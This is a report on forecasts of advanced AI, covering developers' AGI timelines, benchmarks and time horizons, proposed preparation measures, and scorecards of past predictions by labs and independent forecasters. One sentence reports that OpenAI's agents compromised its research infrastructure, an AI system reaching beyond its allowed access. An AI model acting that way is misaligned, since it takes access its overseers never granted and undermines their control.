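# Who Should Prepare Society for Advanced AI, and How Far to Trust Developers' Timelines

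## What do AI developers forecast, and what would society be preparing for?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The best-known timelines come from the companies trying to build AGI, known as developers or labs, chiefly OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Their models began as chatbots and now also work as agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Leading figures at all three companies expect AGI or something close to it by about 2030, and one says it is already here. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both urged society to prepare.

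### The forms a timeline takes

Many timelines are simply remarks, which are easy to make and revise and rarely come with a method that others could check. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put AGI at around 2030, give or take a year. By October, Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Hassabis had told the Wall Street Journal's magazine that he expected it within two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029.

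Companies also publish dated goals. In October 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to build a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run its own projects, by March 2028 (The Decoder, *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*). A goal is partly a prediction and partly a statement of where the company will put its money and staff. The company may also be the one to announce success. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the intern goal (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*).

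Forecasters outside the companies more often give probabilities. One might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 75% by 2050. When newspapers quote a single date from such a forecast, it is usually the median, which is the 50% date, here 2035. This omits the 10% chance of AGI by 2028, which may be what a government most needs to know.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, recommends treating AGI forecasts as scenarios. A scenario is a detailed account of how events might unfold, and planners choose it for its consequences as much as for its likelihood. The study compares AGI with a conflict over Taiwan, for which defence planners prepare without first agreeing on how probable it is. Language models drafted most of the study's text, and the researchers directed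 and checked it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, extrapolates from scaling laws, the observed regularities that link growth in computing power to growth in a model's abilities. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that if these laws hold for "only a year or two longer", the result is likely to be what he calls powerful AI. His forecast depends on that condition, and extrapolating a trend without asking what would stop it can produce absurd results. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, showed this with Anthropic's own revenue, which would equal the present output of the whole world economy in early 2028 if it kept growing as it did in the first months of 2026.

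### How the definition moves the date

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Seven weeks later, Hassabis still put AGI two or three years away. He and Brockman mean different things by AGI, so both could be right.

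Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, so strong scores on narrow tests would not satisfy him. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Someone could run this test, but it is severe for a threshold described as human-level, since hardly any human would pass. Brockman's AGI has no such test. In remarks from the same briefing, quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term once carried legal weight in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman said it no longer had any contractual consequences. OpenAI could therefore welcome reporters to "the AGI era" without committing to anything an outsider could verify.

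Amodei describes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". That sounds like a higher bar than Hassabis's, yet Amodei's date is earlier, around 2027 or 2028, so differing definitions cannot explain the whole spread of forecasts. Sarma and colleagues likewise note that people in the field with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

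The definition of a milestone can change its forecast date by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires the economy to put such machines to work, and that added requirement moved the date by 69 years. Even when the definition stayed the same, the framing of the question could shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. The survey is too old for either date to be a good guide now, but the gap between them is still informative.

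The definition of a goal can also change while its date stays the same. In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit*, by OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), set out a new plan for the company that kept March 2028 as a landmark. According to *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the expectation for that month is that AI systems may be doing a considerable part of the research alongside OpenAI's own staff. This is much less ambitious than the original goal of a fully autonomous researcher.

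### Capability forecasts and impact forecasts

All of these statements are capability forecasts, which predict what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. An impact forecast predicts what AI will do to jobs, revenue, security or institutions. The two are easy to confuse. OpenAI says that Astra can fill out a draft tax return from a W-2, the form on which an American employer reports a year's wages. Anyone who predicted that in 2024 made an accurate capability forecast. Predicting how many tax preparers will have lost their work by 2028 is an impact forecast, and it depends on who is liable for mistakes, whether clients trust the result, what the service costs, and whether cheaper returns bring in customers who used to do their own. Sarma and colleagues place a middle stage, operational deployment, between technical capability and the transformation of society. Each stage can lag well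 behind the one before it.

Developers forecast both when AGI will arrive and what effect it will have, sometimes together. At Stanford, Hassabis gave his date for AGI and also said that its effect would be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, and ten times faster. He has worked towards AGI for more than thirty years, which gives him a standing on the date that he lacks on the effect. He seemed to know this, because he appealed to economists, social scientists and philosophers to work out what would follow. He was also a little exasperated that economists kept asking him where AI was showing up in GDP, though that is a reasonable question about a change he compares to the Industrial Revolution. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) was more guarded about impact and warned that his account of life with powerful AI would unavoidably consist of guesses.

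### Benchmarks and time horizons

Forecasters usually measure AI capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score and compare models. A benchmark might contain 200 programming problems, each with an automatic check of the answer. A model that solves 130 of them scores 65%, and next year's model can take the same test. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models all score near the top and their scores no longer show which is better. Test problems also end up in the text on which companies train their models, so a high score may partly reflect memory. One response is to combine many tests, as the research group Epoch AI does by blending results from 40 benchmarks into a single index. Wiblin prefers this index to any other single number as a gauge of progress.

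It is hard to tell from a score of 65% how much of a person's work a model could take over. The evaluation organisation METR therefore measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Suppose a model completes nearly every task that takes a skilled person ten minutes, 70% of those that take an hour, half of those that take four hours and almost none of those that take a week. Its time horizon is four hours, even if it finishes the four-hour tasks in a few minutes.

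The growth of time horizons over the years is the most-watched trend line in AI forecasting. Wiblin reported in July 2026 that the horizon had doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and about every four months since. Doubling every four months multiplies it by eight in a year and by 64 in two. Going from the four hours in the example to a working month of 160 hours requires a fortyfold increase, or a little over five doublings. That would take about 21 months at the faster rate and 37 at the slower one.

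There are good reasons not to read the result as a date for the end of office work. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and have clear instructions. AI is strongest at this kind of work because a computer can check whether the code works and developers can train a model on the outcome. The people whose times set the scale were new to the code, and Wiblin thinks that an employee who knew it well might in some cases need only a tenth as long. The horizon also marks only a 50% success rate. METR's rule of thumb is that, among tasks at the edge of a model's horizon, the model always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the middle group, so an employer who wanted to hand over a whole job would have to wait for the horizon to double several more times.

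### What preparation can mean

Calls to prepare for AI cover very different activities. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the companion page to Amodei's essay, offers one proposal for governing increasingly capable systems and another for helping workers and the economy adjust. A finer division is more useful because the measures differ in who can carry them out and how long they take.

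Some measures prevent harm before a dangerous model reaches anyone. Amodei wants the most capable models to go through testing and auditing, as aircraft do, and he wants a power to block or reverse the release of any that fail. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and the automation of AI research, according to the summary *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026).

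Defending against misuse starts with assuming that the capability exists. OpenAI judged that its model Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance. It slowed the release to add safety testing, then limited the strongest of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers. That restriction applies only to OpenAI's model, and Hassabis estimates that the leading labs' capabilities become available to everyone within a few months. That would give hospitals and banks about that long to fix their systems.

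Other measures cushion the loss of income from displacement, which means losing a job, or most of its tasks, because AI does the work. Amodei's proposals include wage insurance, which usually pays part of the difference when a worker has to take a lower-paid job. They also include tax credits for employers who retain staff and, further off, long-term income support.

Developers have been vaguer about adapting education and work than about the other kinds of preparation. Hassabis told the Stanford students that they belonged to the first generation to grow up with AI and would become "super productive" with it, which is more a hope than a plan. A concrete measure would be an accountancy course that spent less time preparing tax returns and more time finding errors in returns that a model had drafted.

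Finally, institutions have to remain able to make decisions. Amodei argues that AI can go "from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses" in the several years that the US Congress can take to act. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), one of his remedies is to reform bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration so that they can approve AI-discovered drugs faster. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei also called it "deeply unclear" whether existing social and political systems were mature enough for the power they were about to receive.

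### Who would prepare, and by when

Six groups could do this work. Developers decide what to train and release, and they see new abilities first. Hassabis describes Google DeepMind as "only one actor in this space". Governments can tax, spend and compel. Employers choose which tasks to give to AI and what happens to the staff who did them, while workers, alone or through unions, can retrain and bargain over the terms. Educators include schools, universities and training providers. Civil society includes charities, foundations, professional bodies, the press and independent research organisations such as METR and RAND. The boundaries between these groups are loose. For example, more than 1,350 employees of the leading AI companies have signed a public statement calling for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development.

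Who should do what to prepare society depends partly on when AGI arrives, because some measures take much longer to put in place than others. A developer can restrict access to a model within days. A federal law can take years, and schooling takes thirteen, so a child who starts at five in 2026 will finish in 2039. If AGI comes in 2028, only the quickest measures will be ready, and developers control most of those. If it comes in 2047, there is time for nearly all of the measures, and a hurried law could do more damage than a late one.

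Developers who forecast early dates have something to gain from them. 新智元 pointed out that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing on the same day it published its June plan, which included a March 2028 date. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that raising money might be among the "ulterior motives" behind some of the industry's messaging. These incentives don't make the dates wrong, and developers know their own systems better than anyone else. But a government that plans by a developer's date lets a company with a stake in that date determine which measures it is too late to start.

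## How have developers' own forecasts turned out?

Some of the dates in developers' predictions have now passed. Two assessments from autumn 2026 seem to contradict each other. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a running record of prominent public predictions, had settled five forecasts by September 4 and counted one as a success. Seven weeks later, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and concluded that the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic, while most other forecasters had expected too little progress.

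The scorecards differ partly because they measure error in different ways. Suppose a chief executive predicts that AI will be able to keep a small company's books without help within six months, and it takes twelve. Judged by its deadline, the prediction is a miss, just as it would be if AI had never managed the job. Another method is to divide the actual time by the predicted time, which gives a delay factor of 2. A delay factor of 1 means on time, and anything below 1 means early. Todd's rule of thumb is that events the leaders expected in six months would arrive in six to eighteen, a delay factor of 1 to 3. The bookkeeping forecast falls within that range, so Todd would regard it as a fairly good guide, although the Ledger would count it as a failure.

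Deadlines are better for judging whether forecasters were right. The delay factor is more useful to planners, who mainly want to know how far away an event is. But it can't be calculated until the event happens, so an average of delay factors leaves out predictions that haven't come true. Those predictions have only a minimum delay factor, which rises every month.

### Twelve forecasts

Checking a forecast requires its original wording, since retellings tend to drop the hedges. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes an interview with Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI. Altman described his expectations for AI agents in *Reflections*, a January 2025 post on his blog. Amodei's forecast about code comes from the transcript of a public conversation, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025),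 and his forecast about jobs comes from an interview in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Gizmodo and *The Rolling Six Months*, from Webmatrices, quote Amodei's remarks at Davos in January 2025 and January 2026.

Some forecasts come from companies rather than individuals. Anthropic sent one to the White House in March 2025. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes it and knows of no other AI company with an official AGI timeline. Harvey reported OpenAI's research goals in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (2025), and OpenAI described its progress towards them in *Research acceleration* (2026). jessicata, who collects AI predictions each year on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes Hassabis, his Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the forecast of scientific discoveries that accompanied OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*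 (2025).

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | State in December 2026 | Delay factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | Around the end of 2025 | Missed | At least 1.5 | Morris |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents "may" join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Missed; agents in daily use among OpenAI's own researchers by mid-2026 | About 1.5 | Altman |
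| Amodei, January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | End of 2027 | Open | – | Gizmodo |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed; estimated arrival at Anthropic between December 2025 and June 2026 | 1.5 to 2.5 | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 | Open | – | Redwood Research |
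| Amodei, May 2025 | AI "could" wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2030 | Open | – | Axios |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AGI able to invent its own scientific hypotheses, "probably like 3-5 years away" | 2030 | Open | – | jessicata |
| Legg, 2025 | "50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years" | 2028 | Open | – | jessicata |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | AI research assistant at the level of an intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements | 1 | Harvey |
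| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open | – | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | "Very small discoveries" in 2026, "more significant" ones in 2028 and beyond | 2026 and 2028 | Both had arrived by September 2026 | About 0.4 for the significant ones | jessicata |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Models "might" do "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work | January 2027 | Open | – | Webmatrices |

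Five of the twelve forecasts have come due, and their results reproduce the disagreement between the Ledger and Todd. Judged by deadline, OpenAI has two hits, and Musk, Altman and Amodei have one miss each. Judged by delay, OpenAI's forecasts were on time or early, and Altman's and Amodei's fall within Todd's range. Musk's would fall outside that range only if nothing had qualified by mid-2029.

Whether Musk's forecast has already come true depends on whether one accepts Brockman's definition of AGI or Hassabis's. If AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, as Brockman says, Musk's forecast could be given a delay factor of 1.4, but by Hassabis's definition the delay is still growing. jessicata graded the forecast "mostly false" and added that it is hard to judge because AI's abilities are jagged, far above people's on some tasks and below them on others. In 2025 Musk made a new forecast,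 that an AI "smarter than any human at anything" would arrive that year or, failing that, "next year for sure", which means by the end of 2026.

Even at OpenAI, agents changed work later than Altman had forecast. According to OpenAI, its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, still used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August that researcher used them every day, at a cost of more than $600 a day at list prices, and the research staff's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Altman had forecast the change within twelve months, and it took about eighteen. Counting this as a change that would "materially change the output of companies" is generous, because running time doesn't measure output and the figures cover just one company.

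OpenAI's forecast of scientific discoveries erred in the other direction. In November 2025, the company expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. As Todd recounts, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other important problems by October. The first significant discovery came about ten months after the forecast, rather than twenty-six. Because OpenAI had named a date by which it felt confident, the early arrival does not strictly refute the forecast, and a tally of met deadlines would count it as a success. But anyone who had planned for 2028 would have been unprepared.

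### Who was writing 90% of the code?

Amodei made the most disputed forecast on March 10, 2025, when he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. Whether the forecast came true depends on whose code he meant and how to count it, and he specified neither.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* applied Amodei's forecast to Anthropic alone, which its author considered charitable. Based on private conversations with employees and Amodei's public remarks, it estimated that AI was writing roughly half of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared code seven months after the forecast. A minority of teams had reached 90%. With single-use scripts included, the company-wide figure was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Redwood Research expected AI's share of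 merged code to reach 90% between nine and fifteen months after the forecast, which is 1.5 to 2.5 times Amodei's six months, or 3 to 5 times his three months.

jessicata called the forecast false "in the relevant sense" and dismissed the number of lines as a measure, because a trivial script can produce any number of them. A commenter replied that lines are a fairly natural way to measure an amount of code. The same commenter doubted that Anthropic was the charitable case, since AI may write a larger share at companies whose software consists of routine variations on familiar patterns. Both accepted that Amodei was probably wrong by his deadline.

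Two of the developers' three missed forecasts were predictions about adoption as well as capability. The share of code that AI writes depends on how good the models are, but also on whether programmers choose to use them and whether their employers allow it. The same is true of agents joining the workforce. Models might have been capable of the work well before most people used them for it.

### Which forecasts get counted

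The Ledger lists one success in five forecasts, but only three of the five came from developers. Those three, by Musk, Altman and Amodei, all failed, and three forecasts are too few to support any percentage. The success was the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other failure was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years.

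A grader can also test a different claim from the one the forecaster made. Hinton predicted that computers would read scans better than radiologists, but the Ledger graded his prediction by the number of radiologists, which rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Hinton invited this by adding that people should stop training radiologists, but a growing workforce does not show whether computers read scans better than doctors.

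The list is so short that the score can change quickly. AI Forecast Ledger's issue of August 15, 2026 had twelve forecasts, one of them marked as on track. Three weeks later, the list had eleven, three of them on track, and no longer included a forecast about agents earning revenue. If those three came true and nothing else changed, the record would rise from one in five to four in eight.

The Ledger aims to log the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average. Bold predictions about the near future are also the first that can be checked. A 2025 prediction that AGI was ten years away can't be checked until 2035, so any count made now overrepresents predictions that AGI would arrive sooner. jessicata acknowledges a similar bias in a third tally, which covered eleven predictions about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct and nine were false, nearly all of them too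 optimistic. Musk and Amodei were the only heads of developers among the eleven. Another prediction, from a social media account, was that an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

The Ledger's list also omits at least one success. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that followed. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt no longer ran a developer, but his forecast was as public as Hinton's and much more accurate.

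Todd's sample has a different bias. It covers a period in which AI advanced faster than most people had expected, which favors anyone who habitually predicts fast progress. Such forecasters would have done worse if progress had slowed, which was a real possibility in early 2025. Most of the numbers in his article are benchmark scores and company revenue, whereas developers' best-known forecasts are about broader things such as AGI, jobs and the work of programmers. Todd also has a stake in the result, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he lists his own errors, including some very large ones.

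His verdict of "only a little" too optimistic fits short forecasts better than long ones. A delay factor of 3 turns six months into eighteen, which many planners could handle. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI was for about two years ahead, so the same factor would move it from early 2027 to early 2031. Eighteen months of evidence cannot show whether delays grow in proportion to the length of the forecast. Long forecasts might be more accurate than short ones, because there is time to make up for a late start, or less accurate, because there is more time for a trend to break.

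### Forecasts that are hard to fail

By March 2025, Amodei had given at least four different timelines for powerful AI. Fortune (2025) quoted him saying it "could come as early as 2026". At Davos he said without qualification that "we will have" systems better than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's submission to the White House gave late 2026 or early 2027. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said "another two years, three years, maybe four years", with 70 or 80 percent confidence. That last timeline extends to March 2029 and leaves at least a 20 percent chance that he is wrong. A critic using the White House submission could therefore call his forecast wrong two years before a defender using the Council timeline would have to agree.

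Hedges also make forecasts hard to grade. Altman wrote that OpenAI believed "we may see" agents join the workforce in 2025, but the Ledger's entry leaves out the hedge and reads "AI agents join the workforce in 2025". Taken literally, his sentence could not have failed, because "may" allows for either outcome. Yet a chief executive who publishes a date expects people to notice it, and it would be odd to credit him if the event happens but not fault him if it doesn't. Amodei's remark about AI writing essentially all code by March 2026 has the same "may", and neither the Ledger nor jessicata graded it.

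Forecasts are easier to judge when they include probabilities, but one outcome is still weak evidence. Redwood Research interpreted Amodei's "three to six months" as a median of four and a half months and about a 65% chance of success within six. On that reading, the miss counts only modestly against him, because he would have expected to be wrong about a third of the time. Legg explicitly gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, and whether or not it arrives by then, the outcome won't show that his forecast was right or wrong. Testing a forecaster who gives probabilities requires a long series of forecasts, in which about half of the events given a 50% chance should happen.

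No developer's leader has published such a series. Redwood Research urged Anthropic to make more predictions about the next three to twelve months, with clear criteria for judging whether they came true. It wanted these predictions to cover things that matter more than lines of code, such as which engineering tasks AI can complete alone. It was somewhat worried that its criticism would discourage specific predictions, and promised to praise AI company CEOs who made meaningful short-term ones.

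### Marking their own work

Amodei judged his forecast about code more favorably than Redwood Research did. In September 2025, he said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. Only the top figure would have fulfilled the prediction. A month later, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he replied that it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. Journalists reported the "absolutely true" answer. The original forecast was about code in general, but by then Amodei was applying it only to Anthropic and some of its customers.

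Redwood Research objected to this more than to the original error. A forecaster who is often early is still useful if others can correct for the habit, but they can't do that when the forecaster claims success regardless. Redwood Research has its own view to defend, since it had expected Amodei's forecast to fail and predicts full automation of research engineering around 2032. But it also defended him against misquotation and recommended giving more weight to precise statements in Anthropic's formal safety documents than to his remarks on stage.

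Of the twelve forecasts, only OpenAI's automated research intern arrived in its target month, but OpenAI had unusual control over the result because it chose the target, worked towards it, defined it and decided when it had been reached. The spring 2026 article *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern Is Six Months Away* described a system that would run experiments autonomously, analyse data and make small scientific discoveries. When OpenAI announced success in September, it instead defined the intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This does not prove that OpenAI lowered its standard, since the earlier wording may have been the article's own, but outsiders cannot tell because no test was fixed in advance.

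In the evidence OpenAI published, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose between January and July. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. By October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents were completing 35% of tasks of this length without help, up from 13% in March, and 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23%. These results are compatible with the label, since a human intern needs help too, but all of these tasks are shorter than the "few days" in OpenAI's definition.

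The spring article cites an MIT Technology Review report that OpenAI had refocused its whole research operation on building an AI researcher. The company then reached the first milestone on time, even though it paused part of its training for two weeks over the summer after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. This is evidence that OpenAI can build what it sets out to build when the deadline is about a year away, and a reason to take its March 2028 goal seriously. But meeting its own goal is not evidence that OpenAI can predict events outside its control, such as how many junior analysts a bank will hire.

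### Differences between people, and between abilities and jobs

Each leader has only one or two settled forecasts, too few to rank them by accuracy. The direction of their revisions is more informative. Musk has moved his date from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. Anthropic officially expected powerful AI by early 2027, but Amodei's 2026 essay points to 2027 or 2028. Hassabis has instead moved his forecast earlier. The Ledger lists a 2025 forecast in which he put AGI five to ten years away, jessicata lists one from the same year that put it three to five years away, and by October 2026 he put it two or three years away. None of his dates has come due yet. He and Amodei were once years apart and now differ by about a year.

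In May 2026, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about technology since it launched ChatGPT in 2022 and "pretty wrong" about the social and economic effects, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is unlikely to cause a "jobs apocalypse"* (2026). He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. "My intuitions were just off," he said, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Retracts AI Job Cut Prediction*. His admission of error is easier to believe than his favorable assessment of his own company's technology forecasts. His warnings about jobs a year earlier were too vague for others to check, so his own word is the best evidence that they were wrong.

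Amodei's forecast about jobs is still unresolved. He told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% in one to five years. He repeated the warning in January 2026, but in May Fortune (2026) described both him and Altman as backing away from such claims. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had not materially raised American unemployment (Fortune, 2026). This is evidence against the early end of Amodei's range, which passed in May 2026, but the forecast cannot be proved wrong until May 2030. The range is so wide that most of the workers it concerns would have to make their decisions before anyone could tell whether the forecast was right.

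The developers' forecasts of what AI would be able to do have mostly been off by months, and OpenAI's forecast of scientific discoveries was too cautious. The mass job losses they forecast have not happened so far, so the error in the timing can't be measured. Amodei's forecast about code shows why a forecast of what AI can do may not predict job losses. When he made it, he also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions, and that AI would make them more productive as long as such tasks remained. Six months later he complained that people thought the forecast had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would get less than twice as much done as before, so even an accurate forecast about code is a poor guide to how many programmers the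 company will need.

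## Did independent forecasters do better?

Most independent forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, the opposite of the developers' mistake. In Todd's comparison, which found company leaders slightly too optimistic, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less. Some of the best forecasts of AI's abilities in 2025 came from people who follow AI closely and expect it to transform the world soon, but even they expected the leading companies to earn only about half of what those companies actually earned.

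### Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether those who were accurate about the next few years held distinctive views about the long term. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that came due first.

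The main results for AI concern four outcomes. Three are scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Superforecasters had given the scores that models reached probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, while experts had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The fourth outcome was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. On average, superforecasters had given the four outcomes a probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

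Participants overestimated progress in some climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Participants also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually captured. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better result on AI may therefore be due partly to general optimism about technology, as well as to knowledge of the field.

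Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Forecasters who expect little change do well on most such questions, which may be why people selected for their success in tournaments did badly on AI.

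### AI researchers and the Millennium problems

Working AI researchers did not foresee the recent advances in mathematics either. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey by AI Impacts. Todd reports that they gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem like those of the Millennium Prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the wait was 21 months rather than about 29 years, a delay factor of about 0.06.

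Careless sampling is unlikely to explain the error. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the method of the 2023 round, which the later one closely followed. The organisers wrote to around 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at six top venues, and paid those who took part. About 15% replied. The invitation did not mention AI risk, to avoid disproportionately attracting people with strong views about it. Most questions went to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so the 2054 median may come from far fewer than 1,000 answers.

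These precautions make the survey a good record of what researchers believed, but they don't show that researchers knew enough to forecast accurately. AI Impacts itself regards the forecasts as rough estimates, and they have been unstable. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts every month from a standing group so that researchers can track accuracy and changes of mind. The panel had 339 experts at its launch (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the institute surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The experts were 63 computer scientists,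 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

These experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The apparent solution came about a year after their forecast. One success does not prove a 10% forecast wrong, and their forecast was much closer than 2054. But the panel had an easier question than the researchers surveyed in 2024, because substantial help was enough, and it had the advantage of answering just after AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad.

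The result was clearer on benchmarks, where the forecasts were too low. FrontierMath consists of several hundred extremely hard math problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, forecast that the best model would score 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

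The panel came closer on AI use. Most members expected workers to be using AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

### Forecasters who follow AI closely

At the turn of 2025, 421 people answered a survey run by AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI. Epoch AI later compared their answers with what actually happened. The site had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and they were far from representative of the public. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

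| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
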